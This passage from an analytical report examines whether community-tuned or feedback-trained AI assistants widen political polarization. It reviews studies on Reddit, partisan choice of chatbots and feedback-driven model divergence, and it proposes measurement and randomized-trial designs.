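| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
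| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The two sides moved closer together in the first winter and hardly moved in the second. The reported increase in polarization means only that the gap did not shrink again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a change from the earlier trend, not that the two sides moved further apart.

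The gap may have shrunk in the first winter because of how they classified authors. They labelled people liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning based on comments from June to the start of December 2021, which includes the first period in the table. Someone who happened to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn would count as liberal-leaning and then move back towards their usual average. This effect, regression to the mean, would produce the pattern in the table even if nobody had used ChatGPT.

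This effect would be strongest among people who comment rarely, because a few phrases determine their average. The study finds its largest shifts among these people, almost four times as large as among active commenters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to inactive commenters using ChatGPT more, noting that their comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the previous year. In absolute terms, though, their comments hardly changed in length after ChatGPT's release, and a detector rated them slightly more human.

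The 2022 midterm elections are another possible problem, because they took place on 8 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and there had been no national election the previous autumn. When Wang and colleagues treated election day as the release date, both sides moved slightly in the liberal direction, and inactive authors did not move detectably. This counts against a sudden effect of the vote on polarization. But the check covers only the three weeks up to ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how the end of the campaign affected the following winter.

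Wang and colleagues also moved the date back six months and found the two sides converging, which they take as evidence that polarization was not already rising. Regression to the mean could also explain this convergence. The later months of that test's comparison year fell inside the period they had used to classify authors, so authors would appear to become more partisan that year but not the next.

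The election could matter more for tone, which these checks did not cover, because a political forum may well calm down when a campaign ends. Hostility fell most among active authors, who showed little sign of using AI, and it fell even in comments the researchers classified as human-written. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of the campaign would produce much the same pattern.

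Detecting AI-assisted comments was harder still. The researchers used a detector to estimate how likely it was that a human had written each comment, then labelled the 30 per cent with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. OpenAI had built the detector for GPT-2, a much earlier model. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that the detector was right only 61.5 per cent of the time in a test that included text from newer models. The detector gave the median r/politics comment a 17 per cent chance of being human, although much of the sample dates from before ChatGPT existed.

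Other methods detect far less AI text. The best detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* classified 2.4 per cent of Reddit texts as AI-generated in January 2023 and 2.9 per cent in February, not far above the 1.7 per cent of human texts it misclassified. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found in *Machines in the Crowd?* that the share in r/politics peaked at 1.28 per cent in September 2023. They counted only long comments and near-certain cases, so the true share was probably higher. Even if it was 3 per cent and Wang and colleagues' detector caught every case, humans would still have written nine in ten of the comments that detector labelled as AI-assisted.

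Wang and colleagues reply that random errors average out over millions of comments and that their main result does not use the labels. However, a low share of AI text makes the main result harder to explain. For 3 per cent of comments to raise the average by 0.003, each would have to be 0.1 more partisan, which is nearly three standard deviations. Otherwise, comments that people wrote without AI must have become more partisan too.

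The echoing result depends directly on the labels. Comments labelled as AI-assisted were longer, and a longer reply to a post about gas prices is more likely to repeat "gas prices", one of the Republican phrases. Some of the apparent echoing may therefore come from people writing longer replies on the same topic.

Even a perfect detector would not show what people believe. If the campaigner posts a draft more liberal than anything they would have written, the forum becomes more liberal, though the campaigner's own views may not have changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to what people post. Other users still read and answer those posts, so relations between groups could change before anyone's beliefs do.

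### Politer messages and wider gaps

The Reddit study is weak evidence that ChatGPT widened ideological distance or reduced hostility, but there is better evidence that AI-written political comments are milder. La Cava and colleagues compared machine-written and human comments from the same kinds of community, so their result does not depend on what else happened in late 2022. In discussion communities, including r/politics, machine-written comments expressed less conflict. This does not necessarily make a forum friendlier, because the machine-written comments also expressed less support and less sense of having something in common with others.

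The chat experiment is stronger evidence that politeness and separation can increase together. Individual suggestions made messages slightly more positive, by 0.048 on the same scale, while the groups moved further apart in opinion. A platform that monitored only insults would have missed this separation. But neither study measured affective polarization with something like a feeling thermometer, and people can write politely to someone they dislike. The studies suggest that ideological and affective polarization can move in opposite directions, but they don't establish that people's feelings towards the other side improved.

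Both kinds of suggestion came from the same model and supported the user, but the relational ones were also written with the reader in mind. A community-tuned assistant could do the same, for example by keeping the club's position in a letter to the campaigner while responding to the campaigner's worry about suicides. To do this well, it would need information about the campaigner's views, which the campaigner may not want the club's software to store. The club member might not want the help either, since participants used relational suggestions less often than individual ones. A conciliatory letter may also lose its effect if the campaigner learns that an AI assistant drafted it. Huq and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged messages less favourably when they suspected AI involvement.

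Considering readers' views helps only when some readers disagree. In like-minded groups, the relational suggestions resembled the individual ones. The club's assistant could write a considerate letter to the campaigner and then a rousing post for the club's own forum, where no campaigner would read it.

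## How users' choices and feedback could drive assistants apart

An assistant that keeps learning from its users can change as they do. Suppose gun owners come to favour one commercial assistant and supporters of stricter gun laws another, and each company trains its next model on its own customers' ratings. The two models would drift towards different answers about gun permits, even though neither company chose to take a side. That difference would give more gun owners a reason to pick the assistant that other gun owners use.

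Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this loop the "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. The loop runs only if people with different politics choose different assistants, feedback from those separate audiences makes the assistants' answers diverge, and users notice the differences and choose assistants based on them. Nobody has yet tested whether users respond to differences that arise this way.

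### Who chooses which assistant

*Political identity drives choice of large language models*, a 2026 working paper by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' real names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. According to Törnberg and colleagues, the parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the paid one, so the prospect of earning money did not make people set politics aside.

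About 71 per cent of participants also returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking at random among four. The loyalty estimates that Törnberg and colleagues use imply return rates of about 65 per cent with neutral labels and 77 per cent with real names, so brands explain only part of this loyalty.

Gaps of this size still leave each assistant with a mixed audience. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two assistants, a gap of 10.3 points would mean that about 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans picked the first, making its audience about 55 per cent Democratic. A gap of 19.9 points would make it about 60 per cent Democratic.

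People's choice of assistant also differs by party outside the laboratory. On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity, a rival service, to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed 1.67 million such requests from 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?* and found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse held for Perplexity. The two services directly contradicted each other on 13.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, so the choice could change the answer a user got. The requests can't show why people chose one service over the other, but a separate survey experiment suggests that reputation matters. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when the researchers named the model, but no such split appeared for Perplexity.

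Sorting can be much stronger when a product's politics are obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots described only by examples of the news outlets they used, such as Mother Jones for one and Breitbart for the other. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8 per cent of liberals, 75.4 per cent of moderates and 35.8 per cent of conservatives, a gap of 53 points between liberals and conservatives.

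Both chatbots ran on the same OpenAI model and labelled most headlines correctly, and people's trust generally moved in the direction of the verdict. In a companion study that assigned people to both chatbots, even verdicts from the one opposed to their politics shifted their trust. Two groups can therefore use different assistants and still learn much the same facts if both assistants are accurate. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one.

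Most Americans who use a chatbot have so far used ChatGPT. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* shows that 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116 per cent, but only about half of adults used any chatbot, so the average user had more than two. Someone who asks Grok about politics may ask ChatGPT about everything else, and both companies then learn from that person.

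### Why agreement earns better ratings

The loop would run faster if people rewarded assistants for agreeing with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, including higher taxes for the rich, quotas for women in leadership and experiments on animals. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the proposition.

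Participants were more satisfied with the model when it shared their view, and rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The correlations between people's own opinions and their ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.29. Even the strongest accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers also varied whether the model was extroverted or introverted, but this mattered less than whether it agreed with the participant.

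People rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to the disagreeing one. Very few had started at the end of the scale with no room to move further, so that can't explain much of the difference. A company that trained its model on ratings like these would discourage the answers that changed people's opinions most.

Eder and colleagues measured ratings after a single assigned conversation, not whether people would choose an assistant or keep using it. The evidence on what people want is also mixed, since Democrats and Republicans in Hall's surveys rated unslanted answers above answers that favoured their own side. But ratings may still contribute to the feedback loop even if they never lead anyone to switch products, because developers can train on them directly.

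### What partisan feedback does to a model

To test the effect of training, Törnberg and colleagues picked the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had differed most. A language model wrote eight answers to each question, each choosing one of the survey's options, and 50 simulated users judged them. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one, and simulated Republicans did the same based on real Republicans' answers.

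The researchers then trained two copies of the model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. One copy learned from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and 10 per cent Republican, and the other from an audience with the reverse proportions. They compared the copies on 160 new questions that also divide the parties, and repeated the procedure five times for each of three models. The copies chose different answers on 40.9 per cent of the new questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B.

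Not all of these differences were political. No pair of copies learned from the same mix of users, so some of the divergence may come from randomness in training. A better measure of political movement is an answer's partisan margin, the share of Democrats who support it minus the share of Republicans who do. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers with a higher average margin. But Törnberg and colleagues' figures for Qwen and Mistral imply that the difference averaged only about 2 to 4.5 percentage points across the new questions, most likely because many of the changed answers were no more partisan or cancelled one another out.

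The effect carried over unevenly to topics left out of the training. When the researchers removed all questions on one topic, such as economic policy, and then tested the copies on it, Qwen's copies kept at least two thirds of their partisan difference on average. Mistral's copies showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of the difference between GPT-OSS's copies varied with the topic and the wording of the prompt. The foreign-policy test had only eight questions. If a company adjusts its model after customers complain about its answers on guns, the model's answers on taxes might shift too, but the company could not reliably predict the direction.

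The simulated feedback was also more partisan than real feedback would be. If 55 per cent of Democrats favour one option and 45 per cent favour another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first. Real users disagree with others in their party, rarely rate political answers, and mostly use assistants for other purposes. Only 13 per cent of adults in the Pew survey used chatbots to get news. Lighter training also produced smaller differences. With one pass through the data instead of two, and smaller adjustments at each step, Qwen's copies differed on only 3.1 per cent of the new questions and Mistral's on 3.8 per cent.

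### Four models and 5,000 simulated users

Törnberg and colleagues simulated how users' choices and model training keep influencing each other, which experiments that measure the two separately can't show. They placed 5,000 users and four AI models on a political scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users form two equal groups centred on −0.4 and +0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks a model, usually one that is politically close. Each model then moves slightly towards the average feedback of the users who picked it, and slightly back towards 0. The pull towards 0, called regularization, represents a developer's efforts to keep the model near a shared baseline.

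The strength of users' political preferences, written α (alpha), largely determines the outcome. To estimate it, the researchers simplified the choice to two products. Let 2d be how much further a user is from the less congenial product than from the more congenial one. The chance of choosing the congenial product is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2αd)). Members of the other group choose that same product with the remaining probability, so the gap between the groups is

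g = tanh(α × d)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is nearly equal to its input when that is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. For the gap of 10.3 points, g is 0.103. If d is 0.10, α is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.103 divided by 0.10, or 0.1034 ÷ 0.10, which is about 1.03. Nobody measured d, however. If users saw only half as much difference between the products, the same gap would imply an α of 2.07, because people would have to care twice as much to choose as they did.

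Small differences grow only if a model's audience is more extreme than the model. Take two models at −0.05 and +0.05, so that d is 0.05. If α is 4, the gap between the groups is tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, and the right-hand model's audience averages 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. The model moves 5 per cent of the way towards this average, which is further right, and 1 per cent of the way back to 0, ending at about 0.051. If α is 2, the audience averages only 0.04, so both movements are towards 0 and the model ends at 0.049.

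According to the equations, small differences grow when 0.4 × α is greater than about 1 + λ ÷ η. Here, η (eta) is how far a model moves towards its audience in each round, and λ (lambda) is the strength of regularization. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so α has to be above about 3 for small differences to grow. The table applies this rule to the estimates from the human experiment.

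| Gap between the parties' choices | Assumed d | Implied α | Small differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | Fade |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | Fade |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | Fade |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | Grow |

The main simulation sets α at 4, close to the last row, and the models did move apart. Törnberg and colleagues say that the human results are compatible with both outcomes and that the spiral is not inevitable. Their main result shows what happens near the upper end of the plausible range. Gentler training makes growth less likely still. At the rate they estimate for it, α would have to be about 3.9 for growth to occur. Loyalty makes growth more likely, and adding the 71 per cent rate of repeat choice can produce growth in a borderline case.

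When the researchers randomly reassigned feedback among the models but let users keep choosing as before, the differences largely disappeared. In the simulation, users' sorting therefore had little lasting effect on the models unless each one learned from its own audience. Where differences did grow, the models' starting order hardly changed, and a model that began slightly to the right of the others usually stayed there. A chance difference in early reputation could therefore determine which side a product ends up serving.

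The simulated users never change their minds, so the spiral is a theory of how assistants polarize. Their users would grow further apart only if the assistants' answers also changed what people think. The simulated models also can't become more extreme than their average user, because each moves towards a point between its users' average and 0. An assistant that ended up somewhat to the right of centre could still be more moderate than most of the people using it. Those people would lose part of whatever moderating influence a central assistant might have had, but that is a smaller harm than being led towards an extreme.

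Earlier work studied the same kind of loop outside politics. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) modelled groups that shift towards whichever service works best for them while each service learns from its current users. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) added brand loyalty in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. Their users follow a fixed preference for one company with some probability and otherwise pick the most accurate model. They prove that when that probability is at least one half, a model can end up serving the users who prefer it perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could have served everybody well. The model can't learn to serve the people who avoid it because it never receives their data.

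This theorem applies more naturally to facts than to values. One model can tell both neighbours how many gun deaths are suicides. But if they want opposite answers on whether permits are worth the trouble, no single answer will satisfy both, however much data the company has.

### Does anyone notice the difference?

No one has tested whether users would sort themselves among assistants in response to differences produced by feedback. In the human experiment, people chose among commercial products that differ in speed, style and reputation as well as politics. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing this by letting people choose between the trained copies without knowing which is which. Users might not notice an average partisan difference of a few percentage points in ordinary conversation.

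People may instead respond to what they have heard about a product. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was 28 per cent less persuasive when participants read a short message saying it was biased against their party. If politicians' complaints can make an unchanged model less persuasive, they might also drive people to a competitor whose answers are no different.

If users chose assistants by reputation alone, the models would still have different audiences, but they would eventually stop moving apart. Suppose reputation keeps one product's audience at 60 to 40 in favour of one side, and the other product's at 60 to 40 in favour of the opposite side. Each audience then averages 0.08 from the centre of the simulated scale, and with the main simulation's settings each model stops about 0.07 from the centre. The models would differ permanently but slightly, and the gap would keep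 growing only if their new answers attracted still more one-sided audiences.

### Pooling the feedback, and who decides what counts

The most direct remedy is to stop each model from learning mainly from its own audience. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from simulated users drawn from the whole population. The middle column of the table is based on a population split evenly between the parties.

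| Share of feedback from the whole population | Approximate make-up of the two audiences | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 and 10/90 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 and 20/80 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 and 30/70 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 and 40/60 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 and 50/50 | 3.8% |

Pooling all the feedback removed most of the divergence. The two copies still differed on 3.8 per cent of questions, which is roughly how much they would differ by chance, since both learned from the same population. The fourth row is the most realistic, because it roughly matches the audiences implied by the 19.9-point gap in the human experiment. At that level of sorting, the share of questions on which the copies differed was about 6 percentage points higher than with full pooling. Each row comes from a single run with one model, so the pattern is more reliable than any individual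 figure.

By contrast, more feedback from separate audiences increased divergence. It grew from 20.6 to 32.9 per cent when the researchers raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50, even though the users' opinions had not become more extreme.

Pooling feedback may not stop an assistant from giving different groups different answers if it knows who is asking. Törnberg and colleagues also trained single models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each example labeled with the user's party. Mistral, whose separate copies had diverged least, learned to give the two parties different answers to about a fifth of new questions. Qwen hardly did so. Each model was trained this way only once, but the result suggests that a company that pools all its feedback could still end up with an assistant, especially one with a memory, that tells the club member one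 thing and the campaigner another.

Narang and colleagues propose that models learn partly from their competitors' answers, as many developers already do to save money. In their analysis, this works when the competitor performs well for the whole population, such as a known market leader. The shooting club could train its assistant partly on answers from an untuned one. However, members who left that untuned assistant because they distrusted it might not consider this an improvement.

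Any such remedy requires someone to decide what the models should have in common. Adding up ratings gives the decision to whichever group rates most. Suppose 90 per cent of liberals and 30 per cent of conservatives approve of one answer, and 60 per cent of each group approve of another. If 60 per cent of the ratings come from liberals, the first answer wins with 66 per cent approval overall, against 60 per cent for the second. A developer who wanted the answer that both sides could accept would have to choose the second despite its lower overall approval.

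*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality by approval from people who disagree with each other. Its researchers collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people. The default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Approval was lower for politically charged questions, where a shared standard would matter most.

Balancing approval is easier with two sides than with many. A religious minority that makes up 2 per cent of users has almost no influence on a pooled total, and a balanced rule gives it influence only if somebody lists it among the groups whose approval counts. The baseline towards which regularization pulls a model is also a political choice. Törnberg and colleagues argue that such decisions need public participation, independent oversight and ways to contest them. They add that pooling within one company would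 not be enough if each company attracted a different public, and suggest shared reference data and independent audits. Companies that market their assistants as different would have little reason to cooperate.

### Assistants built for one side

A company can also deliberately give its assistant a political position, without waiting for feedback. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Two of them, Gab's Arya and Truth Search on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, came from conservative social media companies.

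Arya scored furthest to the right on both quizzes. It rated Republicans 70 and Democrats 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, while nearly every other chatbot rated them equally or declined. But when the researchers asked it each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5 per cent of the questions. Its left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test also suggest that a model that picks conservative options on a quiz may still answer differently when it has to explain an issue.

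Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, nearly always conservative ones, yet both quizzes placed it left of centre. It runs on Perplexity, the service that Democrats on X prefer for fact-checks, and the conservative branding and sources had apparently changed little about its answers. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since an earlier test, but the other quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings concedes that such quizzes oversimplify political beliefs and can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

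These products suggest that it is harder to build a reliably partisan assistant than to advertise one. If companies succeeded, though, users could sort substantially by politics even if they cared little about political fit. With the lowest estimate of α, 1.03, and two products at −0.4 and +0.4, the choice equation gives a gap of tanh(0.41), or 39 points, and audiences split about 70 to 30. Pooling users' feedback would do little to make such products more alike, because the companies would be keeping them different on purpose.

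## How to measure the effect in deployed systems

Finding out whether tuned assistants are driving two groups apart requires measurements at each step, from the answers people receive to how the groups treat each other. Outside researchers can already collect some of this data, but companies hold much of the rest. Several companies test their models for political bias, but those tests were not designed to detect polarization between groups.

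### What the answers contain

Researchers can send the same questions from the accounts of club members and campaigners, then have judges score each answer's slant from −3 to +3. The raw difference between the groups is hard to interpret, because answers also vary by chance and from one member to another. Subtracting that variation leaves the excess difference:

excess difference = average gap between answers to different groups − average gap between answers to two members of the same group

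Suppose two club members get answers scored 2 and 0, and two campaigners get answers scored 1 and −1. The groups' averages differ by 1 point, which looks like tailoring. But the four gaps between the groups are 1, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5, while the gap within each group is 2. The excess difference is −0.5, so this question provides no evidence of tailoring. Over many questions, the excess difference averages zero if group membership makes no difference, and is positive if it does. (The Princeton audit instead compared answers within each account, to isolate the effect of memory.)

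The excess difference has no direction, so it would also be high if the assistant gave each group the other side's arguments. A signed difference shows direction. It is the average slant of the answers one group receives minus the average slant of the answers the other receives. To score the slant of cited sources, Hagar counts up to the first three, subtracts the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones, and divides by the number counted. An answer that cites two left-leaning sources and one right-leaning one scores −0.33.

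The choice of baseline and the number of citations counted can change such results. Hagar compared each answer with one produced without any memory, and also tested a placebo memory, which recorded only that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved the cited sources left by 0.035 compared with no memory, a difference that could be chance, and by 0.05 compared with the placebo, which was statistically significant. The increase in conspiratorial sources appeared only when Hagar counted every citation instead of the first three.

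Another useful figure is the share of answers that include the other side's best argument. The campaigners would choose their strongest argument for permits, and judges would count how many of the answers given to club members contain it in a form the campaigners accept. Answers to questions such as when a hearing starts don't need the argument, so the count should cover only contested questions. The share can also make an assistant look more balanced than it is if it mentions the argument in passing and then spends five paragraphs rebutting it.

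Researchers should separately measure how an assistant describes the other group. From each account, they can ask it to describe both club members and campaigners. They can then remove the groups' names and have people from both groups rate the warmth of each description. The indicator is the rating for the user's own group minus the rating for the other. An assistant may be careful when asked directly but disparaging in passing, so researchers should also rate how its ordinary answers about permits describe the campaigners. They could use the same procedure for two congregations, even though the congregations' differences don't fit a left–right scale.

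### What users think and feel

Measuring how users change requires repeated surveys of the same people. Universities and survey firms are better placed to run these surveys than the companies that make the assistants, because users may be reluctant to tell those companies what they think of other social groups.

| Indicator | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | One group's average position minus the other's | People already at the end of the scale cannot move further |
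| Spread within groups | Standard deviation of positions in each group | It also falls if dissenters stop answering the survey |
| Certainty | Average confidence in one's own position, from 0 to 100 | People may be more certain because they are better informed |
| Feeling-thermometer difference | Rating of own group minus rating of the other group | It rises if people warm to their own group without cooling towards the other |

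Researchers should report the gap and the spread together, since opinions can become more divided by group while the averages stay the same. They should assign people to groups once, before the study starts. If a dissenter quits a club halfway through and researchers stop counting that person as a member, the club's average will shift even though nobody has changed their mind.

Party is often a poor way to define the groups. In the data for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide. A study that compared Democrats with Republicans on those issues could miss a growing gap between the people who disagree about them.

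### Choices, model versions and conversations

Researchers can measure sorting by comparing the share of questions two groups send to each assistant, adding up the differences and halving the total. Suppose club members send 50, 30 and 20 per cent of their political questions to three assistants, and campaigners send 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the sorting score is 10 per cent. This is the share of one group's questions that would have to go to a different assistant for the two patterns to match. A high score matters little if the assistants all give the same answers. Companies know how people use their assistants but usually don't know their politics, while survey firms can ask about politics but must rely on people's memory of which assistants they used.

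To see whether assistants are diverging, an independent auditor could put the same secret set of questions to every new version. The auditor could again calculate the excess difference, using the variation among one assistant's repeated answers as the ordinary variation. If the excess difference between two assistants rises from 0.4 to 0.7 points when new versions replace the old ones, the assistants have moved 0.3 points further apart. This does not show that user feedback caused the change, since companies also alter training data and instructions. A company could test whether feedback was the cause by training a second copy on feedback pooled across groups.

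The auditor should keep the old answers and score them again with the same judge. Published scores are not a reliable substitute, because companies change their tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that results for previous models may differ from those in earlier cards because of routine evaluation updates.

For stance assortativity in a forum or group chat with two opposing stances, the formula is:

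assortativity = (share of pairs who agree − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

If half the street supports permits and half opposes them, about 50 per cent of pairs would agree by chance. If 60 per cent of the pairs who talk to each other agree, assortativity is the excess over chance (0.1) divided by the largest possible excess (0.5), or 0.2. The platform knows who replies to whom, but finding out what people think takes a survey or an error-prone classifier. This measure also counts an exchange of insults as contact between opponents. Researchers should also track the distance between groups, since Huq and colleagues found that it can grow while assortativity barely changes.

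### Why answers alone cannot establish harm

Every measure of the assistants' answers could look alarming even if the groups are not moving apart. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattering advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

Comparing users of tuned and untuned assistants does not isolate the effect of tuning. People who choose the shooting club's assistant are probably more committed to begin with, and they may be drifting away from the campaigners for other reasons, such as a new gun law. Randomly assigning people to a tuned or untuned assistant deals with both problems.

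### A randomized test

Researchers would recruit consenting people from both groups who are about to get a tuned assistant. A randomly chosen half of each group would get it immediately, and the other half would use an untuned version for six months first. Delaying the tuning is better than removing it from existing users, because switching it off might not undo what they have already learned or whom they have started to follow, as the experiment with X's feed suggests.

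Both versions should keep harmless personalization, such as adapting to the user's language, job and dietary rules. Otherwise the untuned version would also be less useful, and people might abandon it for another product. Surveys before the study begins and one, three and six months into it would show whether any effect grows, levels off or fades. The researchers should count everyone in the half they were assigned to, including those who hardly used the assistant.

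The design produces four sets of people, or cells, and the effect on the gap is a difference between two differences:

change in gap = (campaign tuned − club tuned) − (campaign untuned − club untuned)

Suppose that after six months with tuning, average support for permits is 6.3 in the campaign and 3.8 in the club, a gap of 2.5 points. Without tuning, the averages are 6.2 and 4.0, a gap of 2.2. Tuning has therefore widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations if the standard deviation within each group is 2.

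Small effects require large samples. To detect an effect of d standard deviations in one group, with a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of success, the number needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of success. For d = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people with tuning and 1,570 without. The change in the gap depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own sampling error. This doubles the variance, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and detecting a change of 0.1 in the gap takes about 3,140 people in each of the four cells, or 12,560 in total.

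The table shows how this number changes with the circumstances. Each row after the first changes only one thing.

| Situation | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gap changes by 0.1, and everyone completes the study | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 30 per cent drop out | 4,490 | 17,960 |
| Only half ever ask about politics, and tuning affects only them | 12,560 | 50,240 |
| Analysis adjusts for first-survey answers that correlate at 0.7 with final ones | 1,600 | 6,400 |
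| Each group moves 0.1 away from the other, so the gap changes by 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |

The third row assumes that the gap widens by 0.1 among the half of participants who ask about politics and not at all among the rest. The average effect is therefore 0.05, and halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Recruiting only people who already discuss politics with an assistant would avoid most of that increase, though the result would apply only to them. The fourth row shows why it is worth surveying participants before the study starts.

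A study with 160 people, as in the Princeton audit, would have four groups of 40 and could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A sample that small can be enough for studying the assistants' answers, because researchers can put many questions to each account. Only a large company, alone or working with academics as Meta did in 2020, could easily run the full test.

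### Spillover and privacy

People in different arms may influence each other. A club member who gets new arguments from the tuned assistant may repeat them at a meeting to members who are still waiting for it. If the tuned assistant moves its users by 0.20 standard deviations and their friends who don't have it yet by 0.05, the measured effect would be 0.15, because comparing the arms subtracts the 0.05 they share.

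Researchers can reduce spillover between users of different versions by assigning each club or congregation to a single version, but this requires more people because members of the same club tend to think alike. With clubs of 50 members, and 5 per cent of the variation in opinion lying between clubs of the same kind, the sample must be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, or about 10,830 people per cell. Researchers can learn more by giving the tuned version to 20 per cent of members in some clubs and 80 per cent in others. If members without the tuned version differ between the two sets of clubs, the difference measures the spillover.

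Influence can also cross from one group to the other, for instance when the campaigner receives a letter that the club's assistant drafted. To measure this effect, researchers would have to assign both groups in a town to the same version and compare towns. They should also stop the company from training the assistant on participants' feedback during the study, since feedback from people using the tuned version could change the untuned one.

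The test would require people to reveal sensitive information, such as their politics or religion, and some conversations might contain medical or family details. One safeguard is to split the data, so that the survey team knows what participants believe, the company holds their conversations, and only a random code links the two. Reports should also leave out very small groups, because readers could identify their members. For example, a town's shooting club may have only one Muslim member.

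According to CITP, participants in the Princeton audit also read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed sensitive information. These protections can bias the results. People probably most want to hide the most personalized answers, so the remaining data may understate how much the assistant's memory affects its answers. Test questions sent from someone's own account could also enter the assistant's memory and become identity cues.

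### What developers already measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with 100 topics each worded five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5's scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138.

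Amplifying the user's view is the closest of the five to affirming a community's norms, and it was among the three most common. But the 500 questions vary only the user's wording, not what the assistant remembers about the user. The test also leaves out web search, so it could not detect the changes in cited sources that Hagar found.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code. An estimate of 0.01 per cent of all answers would equal 1 per cent of political answers if one answer in 100 concerned politics, and 10 per cent if one in 1,000 did. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

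Anthropic measures political bias by giving its models pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as two persuasive essays. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion.

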